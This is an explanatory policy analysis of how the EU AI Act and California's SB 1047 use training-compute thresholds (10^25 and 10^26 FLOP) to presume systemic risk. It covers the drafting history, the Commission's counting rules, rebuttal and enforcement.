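Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models that have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Point (b) covers models whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent to those in point (a), using criteria in an annex. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

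Article 51(2) makes training compute a way of meeting point (a), rather than a third route. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is highly capable, without requiring a benchmark first. The legal reasoning goes from compute to presumed capabilities, and from those capabilities to systemic risk. Recital 111 omits the middle step and states that crossing the threshold leads to a presumption of systemic risk.

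A model trained with less compute than the 10^25 operations in Article 51(2) can still meet point (a). Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it equals the best models in the world on every serious benchmark. Under the notification duty in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider would have to tell the Commission about it within two weeks. The provider might well fail to realise this, because Article 51 does not name the benchmarks or give a passing score, but a provider above 10^25 would not have that excuse.

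None of the recital's qualifications appear in Article 51(2), but this doesn't make the Act contradictory. A lawmaker who creates a presumption is mainly deciding who has to produce evidence. This can be sensible even when the presumed fact is often false, provided that including a harmless model costs much less than missing a dangerous one. Suppose the extra duties cost €5 million for each harmless model, and that missing a dangerous model costs society €500 million. If p is the share of models above the threshold that are dangerous, the presumption pays for itself when:

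p × 500 > (1 − p) × 5

This holds whenever p is above about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the duties always prevent the harm, but it shows how a weak approximation could justify a firm rule. The recital contains no such argument. It moves from the approximation to the threshold with the word "therefore" and doesn't mention the consequences of either kind of mistake.

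### A relative definition and a fixed number

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so what qualifies changes as those models improve, but the figure of 10^25 stays the same until someone changes it.

A general-purpose model trained in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 operations would be above the threshold, and if it equaled the best models of that year, it would also meet the definition. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost twice as much compute. By 2026, the 2023 model would be far behind the most advanced models, but its training compute would be unchanged, so the presumption would still apply.

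Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a developer could match the 2023 model with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold. With 8 × 10^24, it could train a clearly better model and still be below the threshold. The Act would presume that the weaker model has high-impact capabilities, but not the stronger one. Under the Act's definition, neither would have them, because both would be less capable than the most advanced models of 2026.

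The definition in Article 3(64) is more naturally read as moving with the frontier than as fixed at a particular date, because it contains no date and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". If "recorded" did fix the comparison at a date, perhaps when the Act entered into force, the 2023 model might keep its status however far the frontier moved, and the newer model would qualify under point (a). A strict reading of the moving definition would cover only the very best models, since only they "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the Act does not specify how close a runner-up has to be.

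Whether the definition or the number is the better guide depends on what worried the lawmakers. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent keeps that ability when a better model comes out. Defences may improve in the meantime, but a regulator worried about such abilities would mostly want a fixed capability level, and therefore a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve. A relative definition makes more sense if the worry is that nobody has much experience with a model that can do things no earlier model could. A regulator with that worry would want a threshold that rises with the frontier.

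The Council of the EU's draft of 28 November defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, because its "outputs may not be known and understood at the moment of its development". Concern about the 2023 model's unfamiliarity would have faded by 2026, after three years of public use. Negotiators had removed that definition by 6 December. They kept the relative test for high-impact capabilities, but Recital 111 only hints at the reason for it, by saying that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

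### Recital 112: knowing in advance

Recital 112 gives a separate reason for using compute that doesn't depend on what the model can do. Training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Providers can therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model meeting the requirements or of learning that it will.

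A provider that plans a 60-day run of 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate can expect to pass the 10^25 threshold on day 20. If the two weeks for giving notice began only then, the notice would be due by day 34, when the run was more than half finished. But the two weeks begin once the provider knows the model will pass the threshold, so the notice may be due before training starts. The wording about knowing in advance first appears in the 6 December draft, while the 28 November draft started the two weeks only when the threshold was passed.

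The lawmakers wanted early notice so that the AI Office could prepare for a model's release and start talking to the provider. Early notice is especially useful for open-source models, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. A developer cannot take back copies of a model's parameters that other people have downloaded.

Recital 112 gives a good administrative reason for using compute, which is that developers know in advance how much they will use. That would be true even if compute had no connection with capability. Developers also know in advance how many processors they have rented and roughly how much electricity those will use. The case for treating compute as a sign of capability therefore has to come from Recital 111.

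A provider's forecast can still be wrong, because fine-tuning counts towards the total. A provider that planned to use 9 × 10^24 operations could cross the threshold if it later added a lot of fine-tuning.

### When compute entered the text

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for, and treated uses such as hiring as high-risk. It required little of companies that supplied pre-trained models beyond cooperating with the businesses that built systems on them, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains.

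The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems but still focused on high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b set requirements directly for foundation models, then the usual name for large, broadly trained models. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament wanted these rules to cover all foundation models, so it did not need a threshold to identify the strongest ones.

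The need for a criterion arose in the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text. At the meeting of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission orally proposed two tiers, with heavier duties for the models with the greatest impact. An unnamed source said that "size could be a criterion" for the upper tier. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) is rather indirect evidence for this account, since it relays a newsletter that was quoting a news report. TIME also credits the Commission with the two-tier approach.

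Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, circulated a note on 17 October with possible compromises, including special treatment for "very capable foundation models" (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2023). The AI company Nyonic (2024) wrote that the presidency planned to define this tier by computing power. Nyonic and Techzine's report on the talks, *AI Act takes shape*, both mistakenly explained the unit as operations per second. Google (2023) objected that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable as threshold criteria. Compute was therefore under consideration by October, but no figure had been agreed.

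People familiar with the talks told Gulf News that the plan would address concerns about powerful models such as GPT-4 without regulating new start-ups too heavily. Compute suits that purpose because large training runs are expensive.

After the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators still had to define which models counted as "high impact", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). Euractiv reported that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, suggested a first set of criteria in early November. The talks nearly collapsed on 10 November, when larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers in a joint paper and wanted to regulate AI primarily by how people use it.

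The presidency's note of 28 November is the earliest of these official documents to give a figure for compute, 10^26. The presidency described the text as a compromise prepared "at technical level" that merged the positions of Council and Parliament. It told the member states that the text classified models by two quantitative thresholds, compute and business users, and that the Commission could update the benchmarks. It did not explain why compute should be one of the thresholds. The draft recitals printed with the new rules on models mostly concern the rules' overlap with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

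The idea in the November draft seems to have come from Biden's order, issued four weeks earlier. The draft sets the same threshold as the order, and its definition of a floating-point operation includes an "assignment" in the same odd wording. The European drafters very likely consulted the American text as they wrote.

The rule changed quickly in the following days:

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 | AI Act |
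|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the presumption applies | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute counted | Amount used for training | Cumulative amount used for training | Cumulative amount used for training |
| Separate route for reach in the classification article | Yes, presumed from 10,000 business users | No | No |
| Two-week notification period starts | When the model meets the requirements | Then, or when it becomes known that the model will meet them | Then, or when it becomes known that the model will meet them |

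Two recitals proposed in the December draft discussed risk and generality without mentioning compute. The first said that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and also depend on factors such as misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools, which is a fuller account than Recital 111's claim that the risks "result from" high capabilities. The second measured size by number of parameters and suggested that models with at least a billion could display significant generality.

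It is still unclear who first suggested compute to the negotiators. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the "Center for AI Governance", but the paper it cites is a study of trends in training compute. Outside groups also lobbied for the idea. RCG, an international science-policy organisation, recommended in its *Position Paper* that compute thresholds be used to define frontier models. The Commission wrote its own compromise texts before December. According to the legal commentary, these were not public, so one of them may contain an earlier explanation.

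In the surviving record, the November draft already contains the presumption and a numerical threshold, while the statement that compute approximates capabilities first appears in Recital 111 of the final text. Lawmakers probably wrote the recital to justify a threshold they had already agreed on. This doesn't make the justification wrong, but it may explain why it fits any threshold equally well.

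Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the model rules by 7 December, with automatic classification above 10^25 floating-point operations. Political agreement on the whole Act followed on 8 December. Hacker called the threshold too high, while the French government considered it too low. France gave way, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously, as Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reported on 2 February.

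## How is the EU presumption applied, rebutted and changed?

The Act leaves it to the provider to count the operations that determine whether the presumption in Article 51(2) applies. Recital 111 names pre-training (the main run, on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain how to count the operations in any of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. They came out on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky for a provider.

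### What goes into the count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That always includes compute that directly updates the parameters. The guidelines then sort particular activities like this:

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
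| Training existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

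The most important exclusion may be the one for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, its parent. The compute used to generate training data with the parent counts toward the new model's total, but the compute used to train the parent does not. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter parent to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the data takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. Training the parent could have taken ten times as much compute, which is excluded.

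If the company publishes the 10 trillion tokens, the 8 × 10^24 operations no longer count on a literal reading of the guidelines. The model's total is then 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. That makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet, but much less for one who generated the text and knows how much compute that took.

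The counting rules do not mention reinforcement learning by name. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. Compute used for the adjustments counts because they update parameters. Compute used to generate the attempts, including the failed ones, probably counts too, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data. Compute used to train the reward model does not count. The Commission doesn't mention compute used to run the reward model, but it seems to count under the general rule.

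Reinforcement learning can push a model that is close to the threshold over it. Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. If the model then generates 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them, generating the attempts adds 0.5 × 10^24 operations and training on them adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total is then 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

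The compute a model uses to answer users does not count, however long it reasons, because the recital covers only activities "prior to deployment". The rule is less clear when a provider keeps training a model after release. The Commission treats everything the same provider does after the start of pre-training as part of one model's lifecycle, and it tells providers to monitor the total compute throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the recital unless each updated version counts as a new deployment. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and then improves it every month should probably expect to cross the threshold eventually.

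### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method they like, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the processors:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each processor's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that peak they achieve. Suppose a company runs 8,192 H100 processors for 40 days (3.46 million seconds), and each achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the four values gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

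The other method calculates compute from the model's size and training data, using the formula 6ND for a standard language model. If the same company trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, 6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) also gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The Commission calls this approach architecture-based, while Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, call it parameter-based. In their study, written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, they suggest that regulators check a declared training run by comparing the results of the two methods. If the company's processors had performed 2 × 10^25 operations but the formula gave 1.1 × 10^25, officials could ask what the other 0.9 × 10^25 were for.

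The guidelines offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters but only 50 billion are active for each token, using the total in the formula would overstate the compute twentyfold. Erben and colleagues discuss the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

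Providers must count each operation as one, whatever its numerical precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may shorten training, but it doesn't change how operations are counted.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 could therefore believe it was below the 10^25 threshold when its true total was 1.04 × 10^25. This error is small compared with the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds, but for models near 10^25 the provider's choice of assumptions may determine whether the presumption applies. Providers have to document those assumptions.

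### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

Some of the Act's lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. The Act does not set a compute threshold for this wider group, but the Commission does. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, gives the draft threshold as 10^22 operations, and the final threshold is 10^23. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video.

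The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from Recital 98, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. To convert that into compute, the Commission examined eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with exactly a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on only 20 billion tokens and use 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/800 of the threshold. The threshold therefore mostly reflects how much data companies were using to train small models in 2025, and it would have been far lower if they had followed that rule.

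The European Commission says it raised the draft figure because the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. This is a reason not to regulate universities, but it has no bearing on whether their models are general.

The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is above the threshold but is not a general-purpose model. A large weather model is not a general-purpose model either, and its status under Executive Order 14110 was unclear.

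### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for a significant change is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

The threshold is relative because training on the same new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would treat the two differently. But for big models, a third of the original training compute is a large amount. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company could fine-tune it with another 10^25 and still not count as a provider, although that is about the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model. The company could make important changes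 with much less, such as training the model to ignore its safeguards. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, this cutoff is 30 times lower than the one for a company that knew the true figure.

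The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company is below the threshold and the second has added less than a third. Under the rule, neither has to notify anyone. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the modification was significant.

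Measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed would be a more direct test. One of six JRC studies that the European Commission (2025) announced in October proposes a framework for this. Companies would have to test the model before and after modifying it, which small companies may find harder than adding up processor hours.

### Notifying the Commission

Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts, and an estimate above 10^25 FLOP starts the two-week notification period. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep checking as training goes on. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

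Erben and colleagues proposed requiring notification when a company commits the resources for pre-training, and asked for more clarity about how certain the company must be that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission's standard is met when the provider can "reasonably foresee" that crossing is "reasonably likely". This clearly covers a company that has booked enough processors for 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A company that plans 9 × 10^24 and hasn't decided how much reinforcement learning to do will have to use its judgement.

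### Rebutting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can contest the classification in its notification by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

Read literally, this requires the provider to concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and then explain why they pose no systemic risk. The Commission also allows a provider to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. This argument is more useful for a model that used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre. A provider that concedes the capabilities has a harder task, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of managing the risk and will not accept them as a reason to remove a model from the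 class.

The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and gives "scaling analyses" as an example of how to forecast them. It has to accept some kind of prediction because the notice may be due before the model exists. It also strongly advises providers to supply the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of data and how they processed it, the training techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use.

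The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It has said that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, so it reads the definition as changing as the most advanced models improve, although the court could disagree. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 starts in a better position than one whose model used 10^26.

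Before the main run, the company training a 110-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens could train several small models with between 10^21 and 10^23 operations and fit a scaling law to the results. It could then fit the relationship between loss and test scores, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. These fits might predict a score of 52 per cent on a difficult science exam where the best models on the market score over 90, with similar gaps in programming and mathematics. The company could explain that it devoted much of its training data to smaller European languages and built the model without tool use.

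The extrapolation is the weakest part of the forecast, since the main run is about 110 times larger than the largest small run. But even if the forecast were ten points too low, the model would be nearly 30 points behind the leaders. The company's compute is also only about 12 per cent above the threshold. On these facts the rebuttal should probably succeed, because a model this far behind does not "match or exceed" the most advanced ones in any ordinary sense.

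Filing the rebuttal does not suspend the company's duties. If the model crosses the threshold before the Commission decides, the company must assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model like any other provider in the class. If the Commission intends to reject the rebuttal, it must first send the company a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end on the day the company hears of the decision. Suppose the finished model scores 55 per cent and the Commission accepts the rebuttal, but six months of reinforcement learning then raise the score to 85 per cent. The company would have to notify the Commission again because the facts would have changed substantially.

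The Commission should also be a little suspicious of weak results. Developers usually want high scores, but a company seeking to rebut the presumption wants low ones, and it can get them by prompting the model badly or delaying the last stage of training. Information about the model's size and data helps because officials can ask why it did so much worse than models of similar scale. Officials would also want to test several skills, because a model can be mediocre on average and excellent at finding software vulnerabilities. The guidelines do not settle whether one outstanding skill is enough.

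This kind of rebuttal may become common. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. They cannot all be among the most advanced, so many of their providers could make much the same argument as the imaginary company's.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but then the Commission, rather than the provider, has to make the case.

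INNOQ's *Annex XIII*, an unofficial version of the annex, lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its reach in the European market and its number of registered users. The annex does not rank or weight them. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that equals the best models on every test would be a natural candidate, because its low compute is only one of several criteria.

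The European Commission writes in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Models with the same training compute can differ greatly in both.

Negotiators dropped the figure of 10,000 registered business users from the article in December 2023, but it remains in the annex as a sign of high impact on the market. Another of the JRC studies suggests measuring how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

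A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation six months after the decision, but must give new reasons. It can ask again six months after each refusal. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model and didn't, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission amends the thresholds under Article 51(3) by delegated act, which is secondary legislation it adopts itself under powers given in the main law. Parliament and the Council cannot rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, but in practice the Commission decides when that is.

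Governments began asking for a change to the threshold before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and criteria for systemic risk among the items set aside. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to a new figure.

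The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, did not change the threshold either. The European Commission marks the passages that the Omnibus altered in its online text of the Act, and Article 51 has no such marks. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the later dates for high-risk AI systems the Omnibus's most significant change. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, or opened a public consultation on one, by the end of November 2026.

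If the threshold were raised to 10^26 operations, the presumption would no longer apply to Llama 3.1 405B or the imaginary company's model. It would also not apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was among the best in the world. That model would still meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but somebody would have to recognise this without relying on the compute threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes more sense if the Commission also has a good way of measuring capabilities directly.

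In a JRC study, Erben and colleagues favour regular reviews of the compute threshold, with continuing advice from regulators and expert groups. In another, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a capability threshold based on benchmarks. Neither study represents the Commission's official position.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest tests such as MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (advanced science), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming). Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The authority then picks a reference model, whose combined score becomes the threshold.

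A combined score reduces the rebuttal from pages of argument to a short calculation. Suppose, to simplify, that the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the imaginary company's model scores 65, 55, 60 and 80 on the four tests, its combined score is 64. This is well below the 81.5 of a reference model that scores 80, 75, 85 and 90.

The method uses what Hobbhahn and colleagues call observational scaling laws. Researchers fit these to the scores of models that other people have already trained, rather than training a series of their own as they would for an ordinary scaling law. This is much cheaper and lets them compare models from different developers.

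However, the weights come from patterns in test scores, and a test that separates models well may reveal little about which ones are dangerous. The study leaves the enforcement authority to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. The list of tests would also need frequent changes, because a test stops separating the leading models once they all score near 100 per cent. The study recommends updating the approach every six months.

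Another JRC study, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends saving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. Compute could still provide the first warning, before training begins.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

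The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

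These requests concern how providers carry out their duties, and no dispute over the presumption itself has become public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no official list seems to be available, and no decision on a rebuttal or a designation seems to have been published. The AI Office must have some internal list, because Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those models entered the class through their providers' own notifications.

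The EU still relies on providers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its relevant runs. Uuk summarises a November open letter to EU leaders that asked for the capacity to verify such claims. The Commission's new powers allow it to request records and test a model's capabilities, but it first has to know which company to ask.

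Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared training runs. The AI Office has already launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. An employee who knows how many processors ran, and for how long, could use the hardware formula to check the company's figure.

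## What were California legislators told about compute and capability?

California's legislature never declared that more training compute makes an AI model more capable. Such a claim would most naturally appear in the findings that open SB 1047, Section 2(a) to (d). In the first two findings, legislators praised the state's AI industry and listed the technology's possible benefits in fields such as medicine and wildfire forecasting. In the third they warned that "future development in artificial intelligence" could help people create weapons of mass destruction if humans do not control it properly. In the fourth they gave the state government the job of avoiding the worst risks while making sure academic researchers and startups have access to compute.

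That is the only mention of compute in the findings, and it concerns access to compute rather than its effect on capability. The 10^26 threshold appears later, in the definitions, without explanation. The bill's earlier wording doesn't explain it either. The findings in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that both houses passed, match word for word those in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the version Senator Wiener introduced on February 7. If the bill had become law, a judge who wanted to know why it used compute would have had to look in the committee analyses.

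### Wiener's statement

The explicit argument linking compute to capability is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a 38-page bill analysis for a hearing on April 2. Committee staff quoted a statement from Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill. He explained the threshold in six sentences and cited no research.

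His argument starts from the claim that the average performance of AI models is "predictably related" to training compute. That is a fair one-line summary for senators, though it combines the first two steps of the chain from compute to legal duty. Scaling laws support the step from compute to loss well, but the step from loss to general performance depends on which tests go into the average.

Wiener then conceded that performance on any individual task tends to rise with compute "but with less predictability". This matters because the harms he wanted to prevent depend on particular tasks. The bill's list of "hazardous capabilities" at the time included helping someone make or use a weapon that causes mass casualties, and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Models' average scores could climb steadily while their ability to plan such an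 attack stayed near zero for years and then rose quickly. Wiener therefore claimed only that hazardous capabilities tend to increase with compute. Staff had quoted a similar view from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gave the difficulty of predicting new systems' capabilities at specific tasks as one reason to regulate early.

The largest models as of early 2024, Wiener wrote, "are believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP", which put the threshold at about ten times the training compute of any existing model. But by the final votes in late August, the threshold was only about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

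Wiener based his claims about danger on tests rather than on compute. He wrote that safety testing by developers and independent auditors suggested that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but displayed "warning signs" that substantially larger ones might. He didn't name the tests or describe the signs. The closest thing to a source appears later in the analysis, where the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, quotes METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR said that for systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude, it was "no longer obvious" that they would be unable to replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. This is a weaker claim than Wiener's, because METR was reporting only that it had lost confidence that such systems would be unable to do these things. It also described the systems by their capability,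 without mentioning compute.

Wiener concluded from this that beyond 10^26 FLOP it becomes "prudent and reasonable" to test for hazardous capabilities before deploying a model. This last step, from possible hazard to legal duty, is a judgement about how cautious to be.

### A reason to test

Wiener argued that without testing, nobody could rule out that a model trained with 10^26 operations would be dangerous. He did not claim that it would be. Similarly, engineers who have watched a bridge carry 10-tonne lorries safely might want it inspected before a 100-tonne lorry crosses, even if they don't believe it would collapse.

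Wiener's argument depends on a link between compute and capability. To single out models above 10^26 operations, he had to assume that a model with less compute is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that a model with more compute lacks. The premise that such large models are untested is not enough, because every new model is untested, including one that a student trains on a laptop.

That assumption gives only a rough ranking of models. It could be true even if Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were badly wrong, or if nobody had ever fitted a curve. A very precise scaling law might weaken the case for testing, because a developer who could forecast every dangerous skill from compute could put off the tests until the forecast looked worrying. The case is strongest if general performance rises reliably with compute while particular skills appear unpredictably, as Wiener described.

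Even a rough ranking of models by compute can become unreliable as algorithms improve, which is partly why the bill included an alternative test based on performance. Specialised data causes a similar problem, because a model trained heavily on virology might be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general one.

The argument also gives weak support for the specific threshold of 10^26. If testers had checked models up to 10^25, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would have been larger than any they had checked, so by Wiener's reasoning somebody should have tested it too. He could have replied that small increases in compute rarely bring new dangers, but scaling laws don't indicate how large an increase would bring them. The only other support the analysis gives for the figure is that President Biden's executive order used the same one. Wiener's reasoning supports a threshold above the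 largest model that has passed the tests, and it implies that the threshold should rise whenever a larger model passes.

Under the version of the bill before the committee, a developer also had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that couldn't do this had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training began. Staff thought most developers would probably be in this position, so a developer crossing 10^26 would usually have had to take precautions before it had test results. Wiener doesn't defend this directly in his statement, but it is a reasonable extension of his argument, because if nobody can rule out danger until training ends, it makes sense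 to guard the model in the meantime.

The bill that Wiener introduced let a developer make the determination early if its model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". This ranks models in the same rough way, but by test scores instead of compute. It has the same weakness, since the virology model could do badly on ordinary benchmarks.

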